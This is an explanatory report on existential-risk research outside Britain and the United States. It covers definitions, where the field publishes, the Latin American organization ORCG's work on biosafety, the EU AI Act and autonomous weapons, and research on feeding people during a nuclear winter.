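# Existential-risk research and advocacy outside Britain and the United States

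## What existential risk means and where it is studied

Existential-risk research is the study of how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its long-term prospects, and of how people could prevent this. It grew out of the fear of nuclear war after 1945. It became an academic field in the 2000s, when philosophers and scientists named it and founded its first institutes, most of them in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Smaller groups now work on the same dangers in continental Europe, Latin America, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Asia and Africa. It is hard to tell whether their aims differ from those of the older centers, because the older centers coined the field's vocabulary and their donors fund some of the work elsewhere.

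### Two definitions

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" in a classification of dangers by scope and intensity. A danger's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local population or all of humankind. Its intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them permanently. A stolen car is a personal, endurable danger, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

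The second half of the definition covers futures in which humanity survives, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers or a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. Its scope depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Bostrom included what he called "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops into a technologically transformed "posthumanity". A reader who sees no great loss in that would not count crunches as existential risks.

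Global catastrophic risk is a broader notion than existential risk. Bostrom and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković brought the term into use in a 2008 book they edited, defining it as a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's literature, calls this the most widely cited definition and perhaps the vaguest. The definition was deliberately vague, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's center at Oxford, wrote on its page for the book that a precise one was not yet needed. The institute counted an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000 or does $10 billion of damage.

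A nuclear winter could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Soot from burning cities could enter the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, causing harvests to fail and killing half of humanity, some four billion people. That is four hundred times the 10 million deaths that the Oxford institute thought sufficient for a global catastrophe. But if the survivors kept farms and governments going in a few regions and rebuilt after a century or two, Bostrom's scheme would class the event as endurable, along with a world war fought with conventional weapons. With the same death toll, the catastrophe would be existential if the survivors never rebuilt, because the damage would be permanent. Bostrom added that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable.

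Nobody knows in advance how a catastrophe will end. Bostrom held that an all-out nuclear war is an existential risk as long as people cannot be sure that humanity would survive it, but he did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord later explained that he had not rated the danger higher because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to extinction, and of no solid account of how such a war could end civilization permanently. He also expected the arsenals to grow. The dispute hardly matters to an official planning a country's food supply, since four billion deaths are reason enough to prepare, but it determines how high nuclear war ranks for someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would rule out.

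Writers do not always use "existential risk" as it is defined. Jehn and colleagues found that writers almost always use "global catastrophic risk" in Bostrom and Ćirković's sense, but that some apply "existential risk" to threats to a single patient or an industry. One climate paper in their survey extends the term to dangers that threaten the survival and basic needs of a person, a community or a nation. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that many writers use the term to mean only extinction, and cites the website of Cambridge's center as an example. Jehn and colleagues therefore recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name of the whole field, with existential risk as its most extreme case.

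### The core

The research centers, nonprofits and funders in Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area form the core of the field. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising, then declined to renew its staff's contracts, and the university closed it in April 2024. A second Oxford center, the Global Priorities Institute, operated from 2018 to July 2025 and studied how people who want to do the most good should choose among problems. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose projects cover extreme technological risk and the global environment, according to CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. In the Bay Area, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since before most universities took an interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open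 Philanthropy, is the largest funder there.

Effective altruism and longtermism connect these bodies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Future of Humanity Institute said it had helped to create both ideas. Funding reflects the same connections. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended £2,395,000 for the Global Priorities Institute in a pair of grants under its program on global catastrophic risks.

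The clearest source for the core's ranking of problems is 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that gives career advice and draws on research by effective altruists. It scores problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they look. AI systems that seek power against human wishes come first on its list, followed by small groups using AI to seize power, then engineered pandemics. Climate change is last on the main list. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the organization argues that warming will do enormous harm but probably will not end civilization. Climate change is also far less neglected. By the organization's figures, preventing engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what climate change receives.

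AI has ranked first on 80,000 Hours' list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016, and its lead over other problems has grown. In April 2025 the organization decided to focus on the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Two months later it reorganized the list around AI, as it explained in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI.

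Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gave this ranking its best-known numbers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. He put nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each, as reported in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020). These are one person's considered judgments as of 2020. Ord has since raised his estimate of nuclear risk because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He has lowered his estimate of climate risk because emissions are no longer on the worst of the standard paths and climate scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon.

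According to 80,000 Hours, someone who rejects all the views behind its ranking (transformative AI soon, a focus on catastrophe, the weight of future generations, a tolerance for long shots) would rank AI lower and global health and factory farming higher. But someone who cares only about people alive today, and still expects transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top. A group elsewhere that ranks the risks differently may therefore doubt the forecast rather than reject longtermism.

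### Who publishes, and from where

The survey by Jehn and colleagues is the best evidence on the geography of the field. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work, for every document with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in its title, abstract or, where available, full text. They grouped the 3,437 results by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same sources. They gave less weight to shared references that were cited more often in the set, so that a few famous works would not make most documents look similar.

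About half of the documents shared too few references with the rest to be part of the network. The researchers read the titles and abstracts in each remaining cluster and removed those on other subjects, such as the "existential" risk of an illness to a patient. This left ten clusters with 1,105 documents. Four cover particular dangers: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnologies. One contains the field's founding texts, and another covers food supply after a catastrophe. The remaining four cover governance, risk management, how people reason about risk, and transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds.

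Research output on existential risk grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, and nearly as many concern climate change. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, probably because its specialists formed a community decades before anyone spoke of existential risk.

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60% of the publications, and Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially. Very few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Jehn and colleagues link this to the small number of institutions working explicitly on the subject and to conferences held almost exclusively in Britain and the United States, which make it hard for people elsewhere to enter the field. National shares can also be misleading in a field this small. In the clusters on foundations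 and on food security, a handful of authors write most of the papers, so one productive team can make a country look like a center of research.

The larger problem is that the search misses studies of food shocks or nuclear winter that use neither search phrase. Jehn and colleagues name several such bodies of work, including research at the University of Helsinki on catastrophic global food shocks. The search even misses one of Jehn's own papers, on seaweed as food after a nuclear war.

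Language is a separate problem because both search phrases were in English. An article on *riesgo existencial* could appear in the results only if it had an English abstract or used the English term somewhere. Some do, since certain journals publish articles and abstracts in several languages at once, as *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the catalog, notes, but nobody has measured how many do not. OpenAlex itself covers other languages fairly well. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) estimates that 68% of the catalog's articles are in English, compared with 96.4% in the commercial database Web of Science. The English share is 75% by the catalog's own labels, which undercount other languages, particularly Chinese and Russian. Coverage of some countries is still uneven. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) compared the catalog with Web of Science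 and found inconsistencies for China, Indonesia and Russia.

These gaps probably make the 60% figure too high as an estimate of who studies global catastrophes. However, OpenAlex also does not index the web forums where much technical work on AI risk appears, and this omission lowers the figure because a good part of that work comes from the Bay Area and Britain. The figure is a solid measure of who publishes in the core's vocabulary but a weak measure of who works on the dangers themselves, especially in countries where researchers write in Chinese, Spanish or Russian.

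### What counts as outside the core

Work can be "outside" Britain and the United States by at least four criteria: location (where people do the work and decide what to work on), the researchers' nationality, the source of funding, and framing (the concepts and aims that organize the work). Framing might concern humanity's long-run potential, for instance, or a country's food supply next winter. The same work often counts as outside by one criterion but not by another, so the definition has to use one of them.

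Location is the best way to decide which groups count as outside the core. A group is outside if the people who set its agenda and do its work live outside Britain and the United States, and if it deals with global catastrophes, whatever terms it uses for them. Its funding and framing are better studied case by case than used as criteria, because if only groups free of the core's money and ideas counted as outside, their priorities would differ from the core's almost by definition. American institutions far from the Bay Area, such as the research organization RAND, count as neither core nor outside.

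The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people when ordinary farming fails, is hard to classify by location. It is a US nonprofit corporation, according to its *Terms and Conditions*, and the charity directory entry *ALLFED Institute ALLFED* gives its address as Lafayette, Colorado. Its lead researcher, David Denkenberger, works in New Zealand. In an early appeal for donations, *How you can save expected lives for $0.20–$400 each*, ALLFED called itself an "EA-aligned charity" (EA stands for effective altruism). By June 2022 it had received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor within the same movement, according to the EA Forum's *ALLFED* page. ALLFED's place of registration is a poor guide to its framing or funding, and Colorado is not part of the core anyway. Its work in and for New Zealand is outside the core by location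 but shares the core's funding and framing. Agreement between ALLFED and the core is therefore weak evidence that people elsewhere have reached the same conclusions on their own.

An American institute that opens an office in Brussels presents the reverse problem. The staff may all be European, but headquarters sets the agenda and pays the salaries. If the office would have to follow when headquarters decided that a different risk mattered most, it is a branch of the core abroad, however well its staff know the European Parliament. It becomes a European organization with an American parent when its staff choose their own questions and could raise their own money. Because an office can change in this way, any classification should state the date it applies to.

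An Australian philosopher at Oxford, such as Ord, is easier to classify. He works in the core and helped define its priorities, so he is inside it. Nationality is generally a poor guide because the core recruited internationally from the beginning. Bostrom is Swedish, and the university archive's record of his founding paper, *Existential risks* (2002), places him at Yale rather than Oxford. Ćirković has spent his career in Belgrade, so he is outside the core by location, although he and Bostrom co-edited the 2008 book, one of the field's founding texts.

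Funding crosses borders in both directions, so an institute's funders do not determine which country's research it belongs to. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* reported that the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, took money from both the European Research Council and Elon Musk.

How the field is framed has the largest effect on which organizations are counted as part of it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published *Organization Directory* (Barrett, Baum and colleagues, 2013), a list of 131 organizations with some bearing on the subject. The list is broad enough to include the Svalbard seed vault in Norway, an Indian defense institute and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, all of which could do their work without the phrase "existential risk". Most of the entries were still American, and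 the compilers asked readers to send in more from outside the United States.

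## The case for working in Latin America and Spain

Some regions may be able to reduce certain global risks more cheaply than Britain and the United States can. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), a small organization covering Latin America and Spain, bases its program on this idea, which it calls comparative advantage.

In economics, comparative advantage depends on what each party gives up to do a task. Suppose a team in Berkeley would be better than a team in Bogotá at both AI research and persuading Argentine officials to plan for famine. If its lead is much larger in AI research, the Berkeley team should still do the research and leave the Argentine work to the Bogotá team. ORCG uses the term more loosely, for any feature of a country that makes a risk easier to reduce there. A donor also needs to know how much risk a grant would remove in each place. If planning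 in Argentina does little to reduce global risk, funding another researcher in Berkeley could be a better use of money, even if the Bogotá team is the right one for the Argentine work.

### From a Spanish pilot to a regional organization

ORCG's founders came from the established existential-risk network in Britain and the United States. Its first board consisted of Jaime Sevilla, who directed the AI research institute Epoch and was an affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Juan García, a research manager at ALLFED. In *Join Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (December 2022), Sevilla described a pilot program in Spain that had led to a report on public risk management and a collaboration agreement with Madrid's city hall. He wanted to extend the work to Mexico, Colombia and Chile.

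The organization, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, started work in February 2023 with a staff of mostly Colombians and Mexicans. In nine months it produced four reports and four academic articles, according to ORCG's recap of the year. By 2024 it was working on AI, pandemics, food supply after a catastrophe, and government risk management. That year ORCG helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and designed the AI Risk Explorer, a website on AI risk scenarios, with money from Open Philanthropy.

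On 30 April 2025 ORCG announced that its AI work had funding but that it might have to drop everything else. It was then working with the Spanish, Colombian, Chilean and Costa Rican delegations to the OECD on emerging risks, and hoped to start a food campaign in Brazil and a biosecurity workshop in Mexico. No later account of its work as a whole seems to be public. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024) lists a two-year grant from October 2024, so the AI Risk Explorer had support into 2026.

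ORCG is located outside the core, but it is legally a project of a Texas charity, according to its donation page, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG)*. Its founders, much of its funding and its definition of a global catastrophe also connect it to the core.

### Five premises

After its first nine months, ORCG published a theory of change, an account of how its activities are supposed to lead to its goal. It argues that most global risks can originate anywhere, so prevention has to be a joint effort. This is true of new diseases but much less true of the dangers that the core ranks highest. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, and ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* reports that Russia and the United States own almost 90% of all nuclear weapons. The Colombian government, for example, cannot stop either danger at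 its source. ORCG also argues that no country can protect all of humanity, so each must prepare to protect its own people. This argument applies even to risks that start elsewhere, but it supports work on food reserves and disease surveillance more than work on AI policy.

The next premise is that some countries are unusually well placed to reduce these risks. ORCG's examples are Argentina and Uruguay, which might still feed themselves and others in a nuclear winter; Central and South America, where new diseases are likely to emerge; and Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU while the EU was settling its rules on AI. Only the first is a lasting strength. The presidency rotates every six months, and a high chance of new diseases is a weakness, though it may also make prevention there a good use of money.

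The case also has a selection problem, because ORCG looked for opportunities only in its own region. It found several in nine months and inferred that many more must exist in practically the whole world. If so, its findings support local organizations in general more than Latin America in particular. ORCG answers that it picks countries by decision matrices, expert consultation and signs of political will. But Sevilla had named Mexico, Colombia and Chile as priorities, and the first year's main projects concerned Argentina, Guatemala and Spain, so opportunities that arose along the way probably mattered as much as the matrices.

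ORCG then argues that proposals have to fit each country's institutions and that generic advice can backfire. Officials listen to people who understand their interests and have earned their trust. Few would dispute this, but it is an argument for national organizations, and ORCG is one small team covering twenty countries. A Colombian geologist can read the documents of Argentina's ministries but knows the ministries little better than a visitor from London does. ORCG has dealt with this by working with bodies that already have the contacts, such as national risk offices and the regional arms of the United Nations.

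The fourth premise is neglect. Most organizations that work on global catastrophic risk are in English-speaking countries, with some in central and northern Europe, so a new one in Latin America should find easier opportunities. However, similar work goes on under other names. For example, the Global Partnership's *Biosecurity Threat Assessment in Latin America* describes a project on biosafety and biosecurity in the region that the Organization of American States ran with the University of Maryland.

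Easy opportunities may also be small. On Manifund, a website where donors discuss and fund projects, one commenter praised ORCG's senior staff and could readily imagine its projects changing policy. But to the commenter, even the 95th-percentile version of those projects did not seem to tackle the most important bottlenecks in AI and biosecurity. This objection depends on the core's view of what the bottlenecks are, and the commenter did not mention food. The commenter thought ORCG might do more good by mentoring junior staff and perhaps by building a Spanish-speaking movement.

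Other groups in the region have taken that route. Carreras con Impacto offers career advice and mentoring in Spanish. Condor runs programs that introduce talented Brazilian students to work on global catastrophic risks, and a student-led group in Buenos Aires teaches AI safety. In February 2026, a Spanish and English reference site, RiesgosIA.org, opened with a map of 118 AI risks and a career guide, according to ohsem.me's *New Periodic Table of AI Risks Organizes 118 Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2026). But if the best graduates leave for London or Berkeley, training adds to the workforce there and leaves the region as neglected as before. Working with local universities may keep more of them in the region. ORCG collaborated with Mexico's national university, UNAM, on a conference about global catastrophic risks in 2024 and on a book, which was still forthcoming in April 2025.

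Finally, ORCG argues that a common language gives access to 20 countries and some 680 million people. According to a footnote, the 20 include Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Without Brazil, the figures are 19 countries and roughly 470 million people. ORCG says it included Brazil because of its importance and because it is close to the other countries in culture, history and language. These are good reasons to work there, but policy briefs for the Brazilian government would still need to be translated into Portuguese.

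The language premise matters for the last stage of ORCG's plan, in which other countries copy what one government has done. The four earlier stages are to put a risk on that government's agenda, teach officials about it, get it into laws or plans, and see that the government carries them out. ORCG says it reached the third stage in Argentina, where a working manual for the national disaster plan included ORCG's chapter on food catastrophes.

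The evidence that AI policy spreads between countries through a shared language is mixed. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* reports that Chile, Peru, Brazil and El Salvador have introduced or advanced AI laws, and that governments in the region increasingly look to the EU's risk-based approach. Portuguese-speaking Brazil is among them, so a common language is not the only way policy spreads. Spain can still help European policy reach the region, since the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) recommends parts of the Spanish system of AI governance to Latin American states.

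### Diseases and laboratories

ORCG's work in Guatemala is based on the claim that the region is a disease hotspot. ORCG cites one study that places Central and South America among the regions where new infectious diseases are most likely to emerge, and another that, by ORCG's reading, found that the Caribbean coast has the greatest variety of animal viruses able to infect people. It wrote a report proposing ways to prevent and detect such diseases in Guatemala, and concluded that the region had received too little attention and money for this work.

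The hotspots are a good reason to watch for viruses passing from animals to people, but a weaker reason to expect a global catastrophe, because most such infections die out. They also don't indicate where someone might release an engineered pathogen, which is the core's main biological worry. Better surveillance would help against both natural and engineered outbreaks, but the special advantage of working in Guatemala applies only to natural ones. When ORCG summarized its early results, it mentioned Argentina and the EU but no policy change in Guatemala.

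Its map of high-containment laboratories, *Biosafety in BSL-3, BSL-3+ and BSL-4 Laboratories*, concerns accidents. Biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause deadly but treatable infections. Level 4 (BSL-4) is for lethal microbes with no known vaccine or therapy. Some laboratories call themselves BSL-3+ because they take extra precautions in riskier experiments, although no international standard defines the label.

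In early 2023 researchers at King's College London counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, 51 in operation. They listed one in South America, which Brazil was still planning. ORCG found two more, one in Argentina and one in Brazil that studies foot-and-mouth disease. In its theory of change, ORCG then wrote that the region had three BSL-4 laboratories, counting the planned one as if it already existed.

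The Brazilian research center CNPEM (2026) contradicts that count. It says Orion, the laboratory complex it is building near São Paulo, will house Latin America's first BSL-4 facilities. The likely explanation is that veterinary authorities grade containment on a separate scale, with foot-and-mouth virus at the top. That virus devastates cattle but rarely infects people. If ORCG's two additions are veterinary laboratories of this kind, the region had no working BSL-4 laboratory for human diseases in 2023, and the danger of a leak starting a pandemic came from its BSL-3 laboratories, of which ORCG counted 37.

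ORCG warned that its sources contradicted each other and that some laboratories might not be listed anywhere. These problems with the records are the map's most secure finding, and arguably the most worrying. ORCG found no official list in Argentina. Mexico had 32 official standards but no clear statement of who supervised laboratories or what they should do after an incident. In Brazil, no agency oversaw university laboratories unless they worked with genetically modified organisms. Colombia did best, with seven laws and national guidelines from 2022. ORCG recommended a central set of rules in each country and a system for reporting accidents without punishment, because staff who fear penalties tend to hide mistakes.

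The account of Brazil relies on an American study from 2011, and Brazil has done more since then. After COVID-19, working groups that advise its national security council began studies for a national biosafety and biosecurity policy, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Orion Project and Brazil's Strategy to Become a Global Biosafety Power*. Brazil was therefore less neglected than a count of specialized nonprofits would suggest. The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture lists the map in an online catalog, *Biosafety in BSL-3, BSL-3+ and BSL-4 Laboratories*. The map has therefore found readers, but the listing does not show that it has led to new regulation.

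In 2024 ORCG led a survey of biosafety professionals in nine Latin American countries. Respondents gave priority to training programs and stronger regulation, and complained of too little money, government support and continuing education. People who work in a field usually want more training and funding for it, so their answers are weak evidence of how much these measures would reduce pandemic risk. The answers are more useful for designing courses, and ORCG later wrote a paper on what such courses should contain.

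### Spain's six months in the chair

ORCG's best opportunity to influence AI policy was in Spain. On 27 April 2023 (the date given on the EA Forum's *Standards and regulation* page), Guillem Bas, a Spanish member of ORCG, posted proposals for the country's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out new AI rules under official supervision. In July Spain took over the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, as talks on the AI Act entered their final stage.

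Outside records confirm that Spain used the position. On 7 November its presidency proposed that the European Commission alone enforce certain duties on the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. The most powerful models would also have to undergo adversarial testing, according to *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump. At the end of the month France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, as Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*.

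ORCG goes further, and maintains that Spain's mediation was crucial and that legislators adopted several of ORCG's own proposals. It also published an account of its part, *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*. Spain's importance is plausible, given how much resistance the presidency faced from larger states. ORCG's own influence is much harder to check, because researchers, think tanks and civil-society groups also publicly backed the Spanish approach that autumn, so the provisions ORCG favored had other advocates. Testimony from someone who drafted the text, or a clause that only ORCG had suggested, would settle the question.

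Even on a generous reading, the comparative advantage was short-lived. Spain's presidency of the EU Council ended with the year. In its next AI project, the EU code of practice, ORCG joined working groups alongside many other civil-society organizations and had no special access through the Spanish government.

### A regional report and an older tradition

ORCG's main publication, *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, came out in January 2024. A new edition later that year had a foreword by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. ORCG uses Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of global catastrophic risk and makes 19 proposals. Six are general, such as adding these risks to national risk assessments, and the rest concern AI, biological risks and abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios, in which soot, ash or dust blocks sunlight for years. Much of the list would be familiar to researchers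 in Oxford, but not the proposals that governments watch for drug-resistant microbes on farms, protect natural ecosystems and share food fairly in a crisis.

ORCG's three chosen risks are closer to the core's priorities than one might expect from Latin America. ORCG names climate change as a global catastrophic risk but leaves it out of the three because, it says, scientists and politicians have generally neglected the others. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly. In written comments to ORCG, a reader questioned the omission of extreme warming and war. The report's historical example of lost sunlight is the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which killed no more than 250,000 people by the reader's figures. The El Niño droughts of 1876–79, which struck northeastern Brazil among other places, killed 30 to 50 million. The reader also complained that the report barely mentioned Brazil and Mexico, which have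 more than half of Latin America's people.

Latin American governments were reducing a global danger long before the term "existential risk" came into use. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Mexico led talks on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967 and created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in an inhabited part of the world. Its members may not test, make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. In an added protocol, the five recognized nuclear powers promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. Argentina and Brazil, whose nuclear programs had worried outsiders for years, came fully under the treaty only in 1994. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean now belong to it.

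In February 2023, governments of the region met in Costa Rica and tried something similar for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Their Belén communiqué calls for negotiations on a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. By ORCG's count, every country in Latin America and the Caribbean signed except Nicaragua, Grenada and Dominica. Later that year, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Mexico co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

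The region may have a comparative advantage in proposing a ban on autonomous weapons. States that do not build these weapons give up little by proposing a ban, and Latin American diplomats have experience negotiating one. ORCG cites this diplomatic tradition, along with technical talent and the possible arrival of large data centers, in summarizing why the region matters for AI governance. But Tlatelolco worked largely because it bound the region's own governments. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need the consent of the countries that make them, which the communiqué cannot provide.

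The Belén signatories were concerned with weapons that people deploy on purpose, whereas the core's AI researchers worry more about systems that escape human control. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 study from the Geneva Graduate Institute, found a concern similar to the signatories'. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed AI governance experts, with Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay as their main cases and the African Union for comparison. The experts ranked military use as the most severe danger, followed by risks to society such as economic disruption and false information. The ranking pools the views of everyone consulted and rests on a broad definition of catastrophe, so it does not show how Latin American experts judge the core's priorities.

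The study is more useful for judging ORCG's hope that a policy adopted in one country will spread to others. Latin America has no common framework for AI, while the African Union has begun to build one. Ebner and colleagues expect no binding regional agreement soon, because institutions are fragmented, money is short and governments depend on foreign technology companies. They recommend starting with a shared list of risks and a system for reporting incidents, which would not require states to reveal sensitive technology.

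Other Latin American work on AI starts from inequality. In July 2026 Globethics (2026), an ethics network based in Geneva, published a regional position on AI that judges technology by its contribution to equity. Globethics looks forward to tutoring systems in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, and to AI diagnosis in places without medical specialists. It also wants AI to help predict epidemics, which ORCG would welcome because it might prevent a global outbreak. ORCG would therefore have reason to put such a system wherever a pandemic was most likely to start, while the equity standard would require giving it first to the people with the least access to care.

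## Feeding a country when sunlight is blocked

In its most detailed work, ORCG worked with ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies food supply after catastrophes, to examine whether Argentina could feed itself, and perhaps its neighbors, during an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. The work is based on the idea of food resilience, which is a country's ability to change what it grows, and who eats it, before its stores run out. Stockpiling alone is not enough, because the darkness could last a decade. The world holds enough food for about six months, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025).

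### From soot to harvests

A large asteroid or comet, a supervolcano or a nuclear war could each block the sun. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, put the yearly chance at about one in a million for the asteroid or comet, one in 10,000 for the supervolcano and one in 100 for nuclear war. The nuclear figure is the least certain, and it covers nuclear wars in general, many of which would produce far less soot than the worst case.

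After a nuclear attack, fires in cities can merge into firestorms that carry soot high into the air. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it, and the rising air carries the soot into the stratosphere. Rain cannot wash it out there, and winds spread it around the globe. Much smaller amounts of smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose in the same way and stayed aloft for months.

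The soot absorbs sunlight, so the ground below cools. Cooler land and sea give off less water vapor and the summer monsoons weaken, so less rain falls. Crops get less light, warmth and water. They ripen late or not at all, and frost can kill them before harvest.

Most of the research on food uses a scenario with 150 million tonnes (150 teragrams) of soot. It assumes a war between the United States and Russia that begins in May, with 4,400 100-kiloton warheads exploding over cities. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands would on average be 16°C colder and get 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain. In the last ice age, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today. Rivers and colleagues call this scenario the worst plausible climate shock from a nuclear war.

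The standard estimate of what this would do to food was published in August 2022 by a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported its worst case as five billion people on the brink of death. Xia's team took six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 teragrams, and ran the resulting weather through a model of four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries. They then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year, assuming it had eaten its stores and nobody exported food. World crop calories fell by 7% in the mildest case and, in the worst, by about 90% three to four years after the war.

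The losses are heaviest in the far north and much lighter in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, which has slightly less smoke and more ocean to hold heat. In the second year of the 150-teragram scenario, Argentina loses 74% of its calories from the main crops and fish, while Australia gains 24%. The Australian figure depends almost entirely on wheat, which would supply nearly half of the country's calories without trade and grows better in the model when a hot country cools. But the model leaves out killing frosts and treats all wheat as spring wheat. New Zealand also does better than most countries. García Martínez and colleagues conclude from this and later modeling that Australia, New Zealand and Uruguay might be able to feed their people even without diverting grain from livestock.

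Xia's team estimated that 1.2 million Argentines would starve if the country kept its livestock as usual, but that none would if half of the animals' grain went to people. The team did not model greenhouses, hardier crop varieties or new kinds of food, all of which ALLFED studies.

### ALLFED and resilient foods

ALLFED's program goes back to *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, a 2014 book by the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce. In 2022, Pham, García Martínez and colleagues worked out balanced diets for a nuclear winter in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*. Denkenberger and ALLFED both had addresses in Fairbanks, Alaska, at the time. He now teaches at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Pearce is at Western University in Ontario. Juan García Martínez, who sat on ORCG's first board, is the main author of ALLFED's 2025 review of the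 evidence. Others who have written for ALLFED work in Zürich and in Newcastle, England.

The review defines a resilient food as one that can feed a significant part of the world's population. Its production must also stay high during the catastrophe and expand fast enough for the food to arrive before stored food runs out. Mushrooms show why all these conditions matter. They grow in the dark, but they are mostly water and take a lot of labor and energy per calorie. The world's entire mushroom harvest in 2021 would have met about 0.2% of human calorie needs.

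Relocating crops is the most familiar option. Farmers would plant cold-tolerant crops (potatoes, rapeseed, wheat, barley and sugar beet) in the tropics and subtropics, where the growing season would probably stay free of frost. This could feed hundreds of millions of people in the 150-teragram scenario. But it would require huge amounts of seed in the right places, and farmers would have to learn quickly to grow crops they have never planted.

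Simple greenhouses made of plastic sheeting over wooden frames could supply about 30% of the world's food after the first year, but factories might not be able to make enough sheeting. Nobody knows whether the sheeting would keep plants warm enough in a severe nuclear winter, or whether it would block too much of the little remaining light.

Seaweed farms need only ropes, buoys, anchors and boats, and one ALLFED study found that they could grow the equivalent of 45% of human calorie demand in less than a year. People could not eat that much because of the iodine, and many populations digest seaweed poorly. Cost is also a limit, since only about 250 million tonnes a year, or some 10% of the world's calorie needs, could be grown and dried for $0.50 a kilogram or less.

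The last group of foods comes from factories. Paper mills could convert to making sugar from wood and straw, at an estimated $0.43 to $0.91 for a person's daily calories. Bacteria that live on methane could turn natural gas into protein powder. A full diet of this powder would cost $1.65 to $2.81 a day, but a day's protein would cost only $0.15 to $0.25. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), an analysis of the United States, ranks these bacteria among the most scalable foods if farming fails completely, and describes feeding the country on industrial foods as feasible if there is some advance warning.

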